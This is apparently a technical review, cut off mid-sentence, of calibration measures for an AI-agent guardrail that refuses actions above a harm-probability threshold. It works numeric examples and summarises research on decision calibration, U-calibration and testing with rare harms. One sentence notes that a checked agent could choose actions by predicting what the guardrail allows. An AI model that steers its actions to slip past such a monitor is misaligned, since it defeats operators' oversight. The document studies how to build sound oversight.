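*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines calibration in terms of the decisions that predictions are used to make. Its example is a company that sells a prediction model to hospitals without knowing which treatments each hospital offers or how it weighs mistakes. Each hospital wants to know how much loss its decisions will lead to before it makes them. The model is decision calibrated for a given set of loss functions and decision rules if, for every combination of a loss function and a rule, the average loss calculated from the model's estimates equals the average loss actually incurred.

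For a guardrail with a fixed threshold, the decision rule is fixed, and the loss functions are all the possible values of M and F. The total loss is

M × (harms among allowed actions) + F × (refused actions − harms among refused actions).

The operator's forecast has the same form, except that sums of estimates replace the two counts of harms. Forecast and loss agree for all values of M and F only if both counts are right. Decision calibration therefore comes down to two equations:

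sum of (y − p) over allowed actions = 0,

sum of (y − p) over refused actions = 0.

Zhao and colleagues proved the general version, which uses one average for each possible decision. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) define decision calibration by these averages in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*. In the running example, the guardrail is decision calibrated if 33 of the actions it allows and 78 of the actions it refuses are harmful.

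An even weaker requirement also fixes the loss function. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts decision calibration with decision outcome indistinguishability, which pairs each loss function only with its own best decision rule. For a single loss function, only the total loss has to match the forecast. A guardrail with 34 harms among its allowed actions and 97 among its refused ones would pass, because its total loss, 34 × 19 + 303, is also 949. An operator who cares how many harms get through would want both counts to be right.

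With decision calibration, the loss will be 949, as forecast. The guardrail will also do at least as well as allowing everything or refusing everything, which miscalibrated medical models sometimes fail to do. Every refused action has an estimate of at least t, so the average estimate among refused actions is at least t, and decision calibration makes their actual harm rate equal to that average. Likewise, the harm rate among allowed actions is below t. Zhao and colleagues express decision calibration another way. If we replace every allowed action's estimate with the average for allowed actions, here 0.0034, and every refused action's estimate with the average for refused ones, 0.195, the new guardrail makes the same decisions and is perfectly calibrated.

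Two averages are much easier to get right than a separate harm rate for every estimate. The difference is largest for models that predict many outcomes at once, like the skin-disease model in the paper by Zhao and colleagues, because the number of distinct predictions can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. A guardrail that estimates the probabilities of several harms and bases its decision on all of them has the same problem.

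### The recalibration algorithm

Zhao and colleagues also give an algorithm for making an existing model decision calibrated. It searches for the decision rule under which the averages are furthest off, shifts the estimates that lead to each decision by their average error, and repeats until no rule has an error above a tolerance ε. With K possible decisions, this takes at most on the order of K/ε² rounds, because each round lowers the average squared error of the estimates by at least a fixed amount.

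With a single fixed threshold, the algorithm doesn't need to search. Suppose group C, estimated at 0.06, has an actual harm rate of 0.03, and the other groups are calibrated. The refused actions contain 69 harms instead of the forecast 78, an average error of 9/400, or 0.0225. Lowering both refused groups by that amount puts C at 0.0375 and D at 0.5775. C is now below the threshold, so it moves to the allowed set and the algorithm needs another round. In that round, the allowed actions have a forecast of 44.25 harms against an actual 42, so the algorithm lowers their estimates by about 0.0002. It also raises D back to 0.60. The forecasts now match the actual totals for both sets, and the guardrail correctly allows C.

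The decision improved partly by luck. If group B's actual rate is 0.08 instead of 0.04, the allowed actions contain 57 harms against a forecast of 33. The algorithm spreads the missing 24 over all 9,600 allowed actions, raising each estimate by 0.0025. B's estimate rises from 0.04 to 0.0425, and the guardrail still allows B's actions. The forecast of the total loss is now correct, but the regret of 360 remains, and A's estimate, which was correct before, is now 3.5 times the actual rate.

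The paper's experiments show a similar pattern. The first used a public collection of skin lesion images in seven diagnostic categories. Before recalibration, a hospital using the model to decide whether to treat would usually have lost far more than the model predicted. Afterwards, the two figures almost matched. The researchers then tested 500 randomly generated loss functions with three possible decisions. About five rounds of recalibration substantially reduced the gap between forecast and actual loss, but the actual loss fell only slightly. The gap also shrank on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, although less with 1,000 categories than with 10.

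### Errors that cancel

Decision calibration can miss errors that cancel out, because it checks only totals. Suppose group C's actual harm rate is 0.03 and group D's is 0.69. C then contains 9 harms instead of the forecast 18, and D contains 69 instead of 60. The refused actions still contain 78 harms in total, as forecast, so the guardrail is decision calibrated and the algorithm would change nothing. The total loss is also as forecast, at 949. Yet refusing C still has a regret of 120, as it did when C's error was the only one. The interval condition detects this error because the harm rate of C alone is below 0.05.

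Zhao and colleagues prove that decision calibration leaves no regret, but only relative to a limited set of alternative rules. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) distinguishes two notions of regret. The usual one, "swap regret", compares a decision maker with someone who replaces one decision with another throughout, for instance by allowing everything that the guardrail refuses. A stronger notion lets the new decision depend on the estimate, so estimates of 0.06 and 0.60 can lead to different decisions. With one threshold and two decisions, decision calibration rules out only swap regret.

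Kiyani and colleagues nevertheless defend acting on decision-calibrated estimates when the decision maker knows only that the averages are right and wants the best worst-case result. In the running example, refusing at 0.05 produces a loss of 949 whatever the harm rates of the separate groups, as long as the two totals are correct. If every group is exactly calibrated, any other rule based on the estimates loses at least 949, so no other rule has a better worst case. An operator who knows only that the 400 refused actions contain 78 harms has no grounds for allowing C, since C's actual rate may well be 0.06. The argument no longer applies once the operator has separate data on C.

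Their analysis also applies to a common way of recalibrating, which sorts the estimates into bins and makes the average right within each bin. The guardrail is decision calibrated if t is on the edge between two bins, because the allowed and refused totals are then both sums over whole bins. If a bin extends from 0.02 to 0.10, only the combined harm rate of B and C is certain to be right. That rate is 42/900, or 0.047, which is below t, so the best decision in the worst case is to allow both. If the original estimates were correct, allowing C loses 60 compared with refusing it. Putting a bin edge at t avoids this loss.

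The totals also limit how much regret the hidden errors can cause. With 78 harms among the refused actions, the regret from C and D is at most 300, which occurs when C contains no harms. With 33 harms among the allowed actions, the regret from those actions is at most 60, which occurs when all the harms are in B. The total regret is therefore at most 360, compared with the 81,000 that was possible when only the estimates near the threshold were accurate.

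Meeting both requirements reduces the regret further. If the estimates between 0.03 and 0.07 are calibrated and both totals are right, groups A and D must also contain the 9 and 60 harms forecast for them, and the regret is zero. If the guardrail's estimates were more finely graded, errors could still cancel within A or within D, but the regret would be at most 211, because the harms missed in A would be worth at most 9 × 19 = 171 and D would contain at most 40 needless refusals. For a guardrail with one threshold, calibrated estimates near t and two correct totals elsewhere therefore provide most of the benefit of full calibration.

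### Decision calibration at every threshold

An operator who wanted to close the gap completely could require decision calibration at several thresholds. In the cancellation example, adding a threshold of 0.10 would separate the two errors. At 0.05, the guardrail refuses C and D, which together account for 78 harms, matching the forecast. At 0.10, it refuses only D, which accounts for 69 harms against a forecast of 60.

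Requiring the number of harms among refused actions to match the forecast at every threshold is equivalent to requiring full calibration. If two thresholds have only one estimate between them and the totals match the forecast at both, subtracting one total from the other shows that the number of harms at that estimate also matches. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that decision calibration for all loss functions is equivalent to full calibration, even with many outcomes. The equivalence holds only when the error is exactly zero. If each total may be off by 10 harms, the number at a single estimate may be off by 20, and over many estimates such errors can add up to a large ECE.

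### Harms that come in degrees

So far, harm has been something an action either causes or doesn't, but many harms vary in size. A deletion may take an hour or a month to undo, and the operator may want the guardrail to refuse it if the probability that undoing it takes more than eight hours of work is at least 0.05. The guardrail then has to forecast a distribution of repair times, and the operator has to choose both the eight-hour limit and the 0.05 threshold.

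Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues, in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, studied this case with forecasts of how long patients will stay in hospital. Such forecasts are usually required to have average calibration, which means that the actual stay is below the forecast's median half the time, below its 90th percentile 90% of the time, and likewise for every other percentile. Sahoo and colleagues found that a forecaster with average calibration still underestimated the loss from threshold decisions at some thresholds and overestimated it at others. Threshold calibration requires the same property separately among the cases on each side of the threshold, for every size of outcome and every probability an operator might choose. They proved that threshold calibration is necessary and sufficient for the forecast loss to be right for all such decisions.

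The same subtraction argument shows that if threshold calibration holds exactly at every probability, the forecast probability of exceeding any limit, such as eight hours' work, is fully calibrated. One forecast could then serve both an operator who counts only permanent losses as harm and another who counts any file that takes a day to restore. The algorithm for threshold calibration is similar to the one for decision calibration. It finds the pair of limits with the largest error, splits the cases in two there, recalibrates each half and repeats. This takes at most on the order of 1/ε² rounds. In tests on hospital and benchmark data, the algorithm made the forecasts of loss more accurate and left the decisions about as good as before or somewhat better.

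These results cover costs that jump at a limit. Tang and colleagues consider costs that depend on the outcome in more complicated ways, for instance because the operator is especially averse to extreme losses. One can describe such a cost by a list of features of the outcome, but the list may have to be very long. They proved that if the decision maker always takes the action with the lowest estimated loss, even checking decision calibration requires a number of samples that grows at least with the square root of the list's length. That dependence disappears if the decision maker randomizes. For a guardrail with a single yes-or-no harm, their rule would refuse with probability

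1 / (1 + exp(−β(F + M)(p − t))),

where a larger β makes the decision sharper. The probability is one half at the threshold and approaches zero or one away from it. Such a guardrail doesn't need the rule to make checking feasible, because one number already describes its outcome. It becomes relevant when the guardrail forecasts the extent of the damage and the cost is not simply proportional to it.

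## Calibration requirements when the threshold is unknown or varies

A developer who sells a guardrail usually doesn't know which thresholds customers will choose. A hobbyist might accept file deletions with a harm probability of 0.1, while a bank would refuse them at 0.01. An operator's threshold can also change during the day. It might be 0.01 while a reviewer is on duty to approve harmless actions within a minute, and 0.05 at night, when a refusal delays the task until morning.

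Thresholds may also differ between kinds of action, and then perfect calibration across all actions is not enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 for deletions and 0.02 for payments, and the guardrail estimates a harm probability of 0.03 for 500 deletions and 500 payments. If 6% of the deletions and none of the payments are harmful, the average harm rate is 0.03 and the guardrail is calibrated. But it allows the deletions and refuses the payments, when it should do the opposite. An operator with a separate threshold for each kind of action therefore has to check calibration within each kind. Most of the research addresses a simpler problem, in which each user applies one threshold to every action but the developer doesn't know what it is.

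### U-calibration

Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, consider a weather forecaster whose listeners use the forecasts for different decisions. A listener's regret is their total loss minus the loss they would have had by acting every day on the overall frequency of rain. The U-calibration error is the largest regret any listener could have, whatever their options, as long as every loss is between −1 and 1. For a guardrail, the comparison is with acting on the base rate of harm every time, which means allowing everything if the base rate is below t and refusing everything otherwise.

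Checking only the users with two options is enough, even though there are infinitely many possible users. The argument uses proper scoring rules. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each combination of forecast and outcome, and it is proper if a forecaster who knows the true probability gets the lowest expected penalty by stating that probability. Every user corresponds to a proper scoring rule, in which the penalty for a forecast is the loss the user incurs after acting on it.

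For a user who either allows or refuses, Kleinberg and colleagues use a rule with these penalties:

- allowing a harmful action: 1 − t
- allowing a harmless action: −t
- refusing a harmless action: t
- refusing a harmful action: −(1 − t).

A missed harm is therefore worse than a correct refusal by M = 2(1 − t), and a needless refusal is worse than correctly allowing the action by F = 2t, so F/(F + M) equals the threshold t, as required. A user who knew the true probability q would have an expected penalty of −|q − t|. Plotted against q, this penalty is an upside-down V that peaks at t, where allowing and refusing are equally good. Each threshold has its own V-shaped loss.

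A user with more options has a curve made of several straight pieces, with a kink wherever the best option changes. Kleinberg and colleagues show that any such curve is a weighted sum of V-shaped curves, plus a straight line that doesn't affect regret. The curve's slope stays between −2 and 2, so it can change by at most 4 in total. Each V-shaped curve's slope changes by 2 at its kink, so the weights add up to at most 2. The regret of any user is therefore at most twice the largest regret at a single threshold. A guardrail that can allow, escalate or refuse has two kinks, and its regret is a weighted sum of the regrets at its two thresholds.

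Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that no user's regret per action exceeds four times the ECE. For a user with two options, this follows from the earlier bound of (F + M) × ECE, because F and M are each at most 2 when losses are between −1 and 1. No user therefore does much worse with well-calibrated estimates than with a constant estimate. But estimates can have a U-calibration error of zero and still be far from calibrated.

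### Why a good Brier score is not enough

Developers often compare forecasters by the Brier score, the average of (y − p)², where p is the forecast probability of harm and y is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one. Kleinberg and colleagues constructed a forecaster that gets a better Brier score than always predicting the base rate, but is worse for some users.

Suppose a guardrail evaluates 10,000 actions, half of them harmful. It estimates the probability of harm as either 0 or 1, and gets 20% of the harmful actions and 20% of the harmless ones wrong. Its Brier score is 0.20. A guardrail that always estimated the base rate of 0.5 would score 0.25, which is worse.

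For a user whose threshold is 0.1, a missed harm is 9 times as bad as a needless refusal. The guardrail misses 1,000 harms and makes 1,000 needless refusals, for a loss of 10,000 if each needless refusal counts as 1. Acting on the base rate would mean refusing everything, for a loss of 5,000. Under the V-shaped penalties, a needless refusal counts as 0.2, so the difference between the two losses is 0.1 per action. Kleinberg and colleagues write the total difference as 0.1T because it grows in proportion to the number of forecasts, T.

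The same calculation gives a regret per action of 0.2 − t for any threshold up to 0.5, and t − 0.8 above that. Users with thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8 do better with the guardrail than with the base rate, and a user at 0.5 gains 0.3 per action. Everyone outside that range does worse. The average regret over all thresholds is −0.05, which equals the difference between the two Brier scores because the Brier score weights all thresholds equally. If all of a guardrail's users have thresholds below 0.05, the Brier score puts 95% of its weight on thresholds that none of them use.

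A different score would not solve the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for every bounded proper scoring rule, some forecasts do as well as the base rate under that rule but much worse under another.

### What U-calibration requires of a guardrail

Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, rewrite the largest regret at any threshold without scoring rules. It is twice the largest value, over all t, of either of these quantities:

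(harms among allowed actions) − t × (number of allowed actions),

t × (number of refused actions) − (harms among refused actions).

The U-calibration error is therefore zero if, at every threshold t, the harm rate is at most t among allowed actions and at least t among refused actions. Hoessly found the same conditions for a medical model to beat treating everybody and treating nobody. So a guardrail has zero U-calibration error when its decision curve is never below the curve for allowing every action or the curve for refusing every action.

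In the running example, suppose group B, estimated at 0.04, has an actual harm rate of 0.08, while the other groups are calibrated.

| Threshold | Allowed | Harm rate among allowed | Refused | Harm rate among refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.001 | none | – | A, B, C, D | 0.0135 |
| above 0.001, up to 0.04 | A | 0.001 | B, C, D | 0.126 |
| above 0.04, up to 0.06 | A, B | 0.0059 | C, D | 0.195 |
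| above 0.06, up to 0.60 | A, B, C | 0.0076 | D | 0.60 |
| above 0.60 | A, B, C, D | 0.0135 | none | – |

The guardrail passes at every threshold, so its U-calibration error is zero. Yet an operator with a threshold of 0.05 has a regret of 360 from allowing group B instead of refusing it. If 375 of the 600 actions in group B were harmful, the harm rate among A and B together would be 0.04 and the guardrail would still pass at every threshold, but the regret at 0.05 would be 6,900.

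U-calibration is easy to pass when harm is rare, because it compares the guardrail only with the best constant policy. The base rate is then usually below the threshold, so the best constant policy is to allow everything. With group B at 0.08, allowing everything has a loss of 2,565 at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 1,405 for the guardrail. Any guardrail whose refusals reduce the total loss will pass. U-calibration still rules out a guardrail that is worse than having none. If the guardrail estimated group A at 0.06 when its actual rate was 0.001, fewer than 1% of the refused actions would be harmful, and the guardrail would fail at a threshold of 0.05.

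Estimates that are too moderate also tend to pass. In an example from Qiao and Zhao, a forecaster gives harmless events a probability of 0 and events that are certain to be harmful a probability of 0.75. The U-calibration error is zero, although the forecast total is a quarter too low however long the sequence runs. Similarly, in Van Calster and Vickers's medical simulations, models with overly moderate estimates never did worse than either default. Such estimates can still harm a guardrail's users. If the guardrail estimated group D at 0.10 instead of 0.60, an operator with a threshold of 0.2 would allow all 100 of the group's actions, 60 of them harmful, and have a regret of 200.

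U-calibration can even reward such estimates. Qiao and Zhao consider a set of events, half with a true probability of 0.2 and half with a true probability of 0.8. If the forecaster states those probabilities, the actual frequency in the lower half will often be slightly more than 0.2 by chance. A user whose threshold is just above 0.2 then has some regret, and after N events the expected U-calibration error is at least of the order of √N. If the forecaster states 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the frequency is almost certain to be below 0.4 in the lower half and above 0.6 in the upper half, and the expected error is practically zero. A developer who selected guardrails by their U-calibration error could therefore choose one that understates the risk of the most dangerous actions.

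Researchers also give different accounts of how small changes in the estimates affect U-calibration error. Kleinberg and colleagues call U-calibration robust to slight perturbations, but in their example every estimate moves towards the actual outcome. Qiao and Zhao move the estimates the other way, from 0.5 to just below it for events that happen and just above it for events that don't. The error jumps from zero to a fixed fraction of the number of events. They prove that any measure must jump in this way if it limits every user's regret and gives perfectly calibrated forecasts a low error. The jump is appropriate for a guardrail with a fixed threshold, because moving estimates across the threshold changes the guardrail's decisions.

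### Calibration decision loss

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, use a much stronger benchmark than the constant policy. They measure how much a user would gain from replacing every estimate p with the actual rate r(p), which is the best possible post-processing. The calibration decision loss is the largest such gain per action for any user whose payoffs are between 0 and 1. It is zero only if the estimates are perfectly calibrated.

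Group B's error now matters, but only for users whose thresholds fall between the estimated rate of 0.04 and the actual rate of 0.08, because only they get a wrong decision. The regret, measured in each user's own needless refusals, is 600 at a threshold just above 0.04, 360 at 0.05 and 86 at 0.07. It is zero at thresholds of 0.04 or below and 0.08 or above.

Calculating the calibration decision loss requires putting all these users on the same scale. For thresholds below one half, the loss from a missed harm is at most 1 on Hu and Wu's scale. At a threshold just above 0.04, a missed harm is 24 times as bad as a needless refusal, so a regret of 600 needless refusals equals 25 missed harms. Over 10,000 actions, that is a loss of 0.0025 per action. Checking only users with two options again gives the right answer to within a factor of two.

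Hu and Wu prove that calibration decision loss is related to ECE by

ECE² ≤ calibration decision loss ≤ 2 × ECE.

For users with two options, the upper bound follows from the regret formula because F + M is at most 2 on this scale. The lower bound comes from a user whose payoff is 1 minus the Brier penalty. Correcting the estimates raises this user's payoff by exactly the average of (r(p) − p)², and an average of squares is always at least the square of the average.

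The two bounds can be far apart because an error in one estimate affects only users with thresholds between the estimate and the actual rate. Suppose a guardrail gives 100 evenly spaced estimates to 100 actions each, and every estimate is off by 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1. For a user with a threshold of 0.5, who loses 1 from either mistake, only estimates within 0.1 of the threshold can lead to a wrong decision. About 20 are that close, and when their actual rates fall on the other side of the threshold, they are 0.05 past it on average, so the regret is at most about 0.02. This simplifies an example from Hu and Wu, who show that the regret shrinks much faster than the ECE as the number of actions grows.

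A low ECE is therefore sufficient for every user, though it may be a stricter requirement than any one user needs. When all of the error is in one group, as with group B, the ECE does not overstate the worst-affected user's loss. The ECE is 0.0024 and that user loses 0.0025.

Users with low thresholds need a smaller error than this common scale suggests. A loss of 0.0025 missed harms per action is equivalent to 0.0475 needless refusals per action at a threshold of 0.05, but to about 2.5 at a threshold of 0.001. That is worse than refusing every action, which causes at most one needless refusal per action. A developer who knows the range of thresholds in use can calculate the regret at each one in needless refusals. The lowest threshold will then usually determine how accurate the estimates must be, and errors that matter only at thresholds outside the range can be ignored.

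Whether users need protection against the best post-processing, or only against the best constant, depends partly on what controls the events. Kleinberg and colleagues see no obvious benefit in full calibration for forecasts of the weather, which doesn't respond to anyone's decisions. They think it may be worth requiring when whoever controls the events cares which decision the user makes. A guardrail is closer to the second case if the agent it checks can choose actions based on which ones it expects the guardrail to allow.

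### Cutoff calibration error

Constant policies are too weak an alternative, but the best post-processing may be unrealistically strong. Rossellini and colleagues propose a measure between the two, the cutoff calibration error. For each interval of estimates, they add up y − p over the actions whose estimates fall in it and divide by the total number of actions. The error is the largest absolute value of this result across all intervals.

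When only group B is wrong, the interval containing B alone has 24 more harms than forecast, so the cutoff calibration error is 0.0024. The measure also detects the cancelling errors in groups C and D that decision calibration misses. The interval containing only C has 9 fewer harms than forecast, so the cutoff calibration error is 0.0009.

A low error guarantees that no user could gain much by moving the cut-off. Suppose a user with threshold t considers also refusing the actions with estimates from s up to t. The gain, averaged over all actions, is (F + M) times the average of y − t, with actions outside the interval counting as zero. Because every estimate in the interval is below t, y − t is smaller than y − p. The gain is therefore at most

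(F + M) × (cutoff calibration error).

The same argument works for raising the cut-off. Rossellini and colleagues prove a version for all monotone post-processing, with an extra factor of 2 to cover rules that reverse the order of the estimates and so change decisions on two separate intervals. With group B at 0.08 and a threshold of 0.05, the bound for a moved cut-off is 20 × 0.0024 per action, or 480 in total, and the actual gain from refusing B is 360.

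At any threshold, the estimates for the allowed actions form an interval, and so do those for the refused actions. A cutoff calibration error of 0.001 therefore means that, for 10,000 actions, the number of harms in each set is within 10 of the forecast at every threshold. This is approximate decision calibration at all thresholds. U-calibration does not guarantee this. With group B at 0.08, the operator expects 33 missed harms and gets 57, even though the U-calibration error is zero.

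A guardrail can have a low cutoff calibration error even if neighbouring estimates are alternately too low and too high. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 actions fall into ten equal groups with estimates of 0.100, 0.101 and so on up to 0.109. Their actual harm rates alternate between 0.20 and 0, and all the other estimates are correct. The ECE is about 0.01, but the cutoff calibration error is only about 0.0015, because the errors nearly cancel over any longer interval. An operator with a threshold of 0.05 refuses all 1,000 actions, 900 of them needlessly. Allowing the five groups with no harmful actions would avoid 500 needless refusals, but no other single cut-off would do better than 0.05. Few guardrails are likely to make errors in such a regular pattern, but the example shows that the ECE can be several times larger than the cutoff calibration error.

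Rossellini and colleagues prove that the cutoff calibration error is never more than the ECE and never less than one ninth of the squared distance from calibration. They compared the three measures in 100 simulation runs, each with 500 data points whose true probabilities were a random blend of a straight line and a parabola that was high at both ends and zero in the middle. They then fitted a logistic regression, whose curve can only rise or only fall, so its estimates were further off when the parabola had more weight. They used a decision threshold of 0.35.

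In the runs with a low ECE or a low cutoff calibration error, acting on the estimates caused little loss. The relationship between the distance from calibration and the loss was noisy and sometimes negligible. The simulation illustrates the theory well, but it covers one kind of model at one threshold, which is much higher than a guardrail against serious harm would use. The researchers also calculated all three measures from the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice.

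### How much post-processing to allow for

The alternating example depends on which corrections count as reasonable alternatives. Rossellini and colleagues consider only monotone corrections, and Bairaktari and colleagues object that this restriction is arbitrary. Gopalan and colleagues make the choice a parameter by defining calibration decision loss relative to a chosen family of post-processings. The loss measures the most any user could gain from a correction in that family.

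For increasing corrections, which can only move the cutoff, they prove that this restricted loss is at most a constant times the cutoff calibration error and at least a constant times its square. The upper bound is essentially from Rossellini and colleagues. The lower bound is new and means that a low cutoff calibration error is close to necessary for a low restricted loss. For example, if no user could gain more than 0.0001 by moving a cutoff, the cutoff calibration error is at most of the order of 0.01.

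A wider family of rules allows the refused estimates to form up to r separate intervals. With r = 1, it includes the rule that refuses group C but allows group D, which no single cut-off can do. Cutoff calibration still limits the gain from these rules. Each interval on which the decision changes adds at most (F + M) times the cutoff calibration error, and a rule with r refused intervals differs from the original on at most r + 1 intervals. The total gain is therefore at most (r + 1)(F + M) times the error, so the guarantee weakens gradually as r grows. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, a 2026 paper that builds its measure from the ranks of the estimates, proves a similar guarantee against post-processing with a limited number of rising and falling pieces.

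Gopalan and colleagues also considered corrections that change no faster than the estimate does. Even these corrections can move back and forth across t by tiny amounts, reversing the decision each time. If all such corrections are allowed, no finite amount of data is enough to check the resulting loss.

In general, the correction in a family that is best for one threshold may be wrong for another, but Gopalan and colleagues prove that a single increasing correction is at least as good as every other increasing correction for all users. If B's actual rate is 0.08 and C's is 0.06, that correction gives both groups their combined rate of 66/900, or 0.073. An operator with a threshold of 0.05 then correctly refuses both, and one with a threshold of 0.10 correctly allows both. At 0.07 the guardrail refuses C needlessly, but no increasing correction could refuse B and allow C.

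### Guarantees for a stream of actions

Theorists also compare these measures by how low a forecaster can keep them over a long sequence of events. The forecaster gives a probability for each event before learning its outcome, and must keep the error low even if an adversary who knows its method chooses the outcomes. The total error over N events should grow more slowly than N, so that the error per event approaches zero.

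For U-calibration, Kleinberg and colleagues give an algorithm whose expected total error is of the order of √N. If h is the harm rate among the first k actions, the algorithm draws its next estimate at random so that, for any threshold t below 1, the probability of an estimate no higher than t is

1 / (1 + exp(−2k(t − h)/√N)).

The product k(t − h) is t times the number of past actions minus the number of past harms, and it is positive when allowing everything would have been better so far. A user at threshold t therefore allows the next action with the same probability as Hedge, a standard algorithm that shifts weight towards whichever option has done better in the past. A single random estimate achieves this for every threshold at once. The estimate must be random because an adversary who could predict it could cause harm whenever the estimate was below 0.5 and prevent harm otherwise.

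This algorithm achieves U-calibration without using any information about the action it is evaluating, so its estimates cannot distinguish a harmful action from a harmless one. This is another sign of how weak the requirement is. The algorithm's random estimates can also cause needless refusals at the start. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a sequence in which the event never happens. Over roughly the first √N rounds, the algorithm still estimates a probability of 1 at least 12% of the time. A guardrail planned for 10,000 harmless actions would therefore refuse at least 12 or so of the first 100, whatever the threshold.

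Frongillo and colleagues add the noise directly to the running average and shrink it as data accumulate. Total regret then grows only as log N under smooth scoring rules such as the Brier score, and still as √N, up to logarithmic factors, under every other bounded scoring rule. Threshold losses are discontinuous, so a guardrail's users keep the √N guarantee they already had.

Stronger measures grow at similar rates, except for the ECE.

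| Measure, as a total over N events | Best guarantee known | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|
| U-calibration error | √N | √N |
| Distance from calibration | √N | √N |
| Cutoff calibration error | √(N log N) | √N |
| Calibration decision loss | √N log N | √N |
| ECE | slightly below N^(2/3) | N^0.544 |

The entry for cutoff calibration error comes from Qiao and Zhao, who give an algorithm for step calibration error, the largest total of y − p over all estimates up to some cut-off. Any interval is the difference between two such sets, so cutoff and step calibration error agree to within a factor of two. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) settled the entry for distance from calibration in November 2026. Until then, the best proven lower bound was N^(1/3). The paper's adversary makes the event more likely when more events have happened than the forecasts predicted,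 so a forecaster who tries to compensate for past errors makes new ones.

*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) notes that the gap between the two rates remains open for the ECE. Hu and Wu's algorithm avoids this problem by controlling calibration decision loss directly. *Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration* (2025) shows that, for important classes of loss, the total regret against post-processing grows only as about N^(1/3). These classes cannot include threshold decisions, because independent coin flips already force a regret of order √N on a user with a threshold of 0.5.

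These rates leave out constants and are less favourable in practice than they look. If the constants were 1, √N log N would be smaller than N^(2/3) only after more than 20 million events. The rates also don't show the effect of a low threshold. If the regret at each threshold were exactly √N in the V-shaped units, where a needless refusal counts as a loss of 2t, the average regret per action would fall below the loss from one needless refusal after 100 actions for t = 0.05, but only after 250,000 for t = 0.001. The forecaster must also learn every outcome, including those of refused actions.

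### Comparing the requirements

Decision calibration, having no better cut-off and having no better post-processing are each equivalent to full calibration if they hold exactly at every threshold. These three conditions differ when an operator needs only one threshold, or when some error remains. U-calibration is weaker in both cases.

| Requirement | Ruled out at one threshold | Measure for all thresholds | Ruled out if that measure is small |
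|---|---|---|---|
| No constant policy does better | Being worse than allowing everything or refusing everything | U-calibration error | The same, by any large amount, for every user |
| Harm totals match the forecast (decision calibration) | Being worse than either constant policy; a wrong forecast of missed harms or total loss | Cutoff calibration error | Large errors in the harm totals at any threshold |
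| No other cut-off does better | A cut-off that is too high or too low | Cutoff calibration error | Large gains from moving the cut-off, for every user |
| No post-processing does better | Any estimate on the wrong side of t | Calibration decision loss | Large gains from any correction, for every user |
| Estimates match harm rates on average | Depends on how small the error is compared with t | ECE | All of the above |

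## Testing calibration when harm is rare and refused actions have no outcome

To check any of these requirements, an operator must compare the guardrail's estimates with the outcomes of actions. Some requirements cannot be checked this way, however many outcomes the operator collects. Others need only a moderate number, but serious harms are so rare that collecting even a moderate number of them takes a long time. Refused actions also have no outcomes to compare with the estimates.

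### What a finite sample can show

If a guardrail gives continuous estimates, such as 0.04137 and 0.04138, no general test can establish that its expected calibration error (ECE) is low. Each estimate appears only once in the sample, and one outcome is almost no evidence of the harm rate at that estimate.

Gopalan and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases in which the estimates are spread evenly over k values between 0.25 and 0.75. In the first, an action with estimate p causes harm with probability p, so the estimates are calibrated. In the second, one outcome is drawn for each value p, with probability p of harm, and every action with that estimate has that outcome. The ECE is then at least 0.25. Yet the two cases produce statistically identical data until some estimate appears twice. By the birthday paradox, a repeat becomes likely only after about √k actions, or 1,000 if there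 are a million possible estimates, and continuous estimates never repeat.

Unrestricted calibration decision loss has the same problem, because it is never smaller than the square of the ECE. A guardrail can avoid the problem by giving fewer distinct estimates. Rossellini and colleagues prove that if a procedure guarantees a low ECE from n outcomes, whatever the data, then nearly all of its estimates must usually come from a set of at most n² values. Rounding every estimate to one of ten values would be enough, and the guardrail in the running example gives only four.

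For weaker requirements, the amount of data needed depends on how many alternative decision rules the requirement covers. Gopalan and colleagues measure this with the VC dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of estimates for which the rules can produce every combination of allowing and refusing. For rules with a single cut-off, d is 1, because no such rule can refuse the lower of two estimates and allow the higher. For rules that refuse up to r separate intervals, d is 2r, and for unrestricted rules it is infinite. Up to a logarithmic factor, d/ε² outcomes are enough to measure the calibration decision loss to within ε. Even distinguishing perfect calibration from a loss of 1/8 requires at least on the order of √d outcomes. These bounds are far apart, but both are infinite when d is infinite.

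The cutoff calibration error can be estimated from a finite sample because it is computed only over intervals of estimates. Rossellini and colleagues prove that the value in a sample of n outcomes is within about 22/√n of the true value with 95% probability. With 10,000 outcomes, the margin is 0.22, but the error in group B that caused 360 needless refusals produces a cutoff calibration error of only 0.0024. A margin of 0.001 would require about 500 million outcomes.

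The real sampling error is much smaller when harm is rare. If group B's estimate of 0.04 is right, its 600 actions will cause 24 harms on average, with a standard deviation of 4.8. If the actual rate is 0.08, they will cause 48 on average, which is five standard deviations above 24. So 10,000 actions are plenty to detect the error.

The two totals in decision calibration are just as easy to test. If the guardrail is calibrated, the number of harms has a standard deviation of 5.7 around the forecast of 33 among allowed actions, and 6.4 around the forecast of 78 among refused actions. An error in group C, where the actual harm rate is 0.03 instead of the forecast 0.06, lowers the expected total among refused actions to 69. That is 1.4 standard deviations below the forecast and could easily be chance. Detecting the error with 80% probability would take nearly 40,000 actions.

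An operator must also decide what to do if the guardrail fails the test. Rossellini and colleagues suggest replacing a model that fails with a constant estimate equal to the base rate, which is sure to be nearly calibrated. In the running example, the guardrail would then allow every action. Sending every action to a reviewer would be safer.

### A measure based on ranks

In practice, developers usually estimate the ECE by sorting the estimates into bins and comparing averages. With too few bins, errors in opposite directions cancel, and with too many, random variation looks like miscalibration. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, from September 2026, avoids choosing bins. It lists the actions in order of their estimates, multiplies each action's error, y − p, by its neighbour's, and averages:

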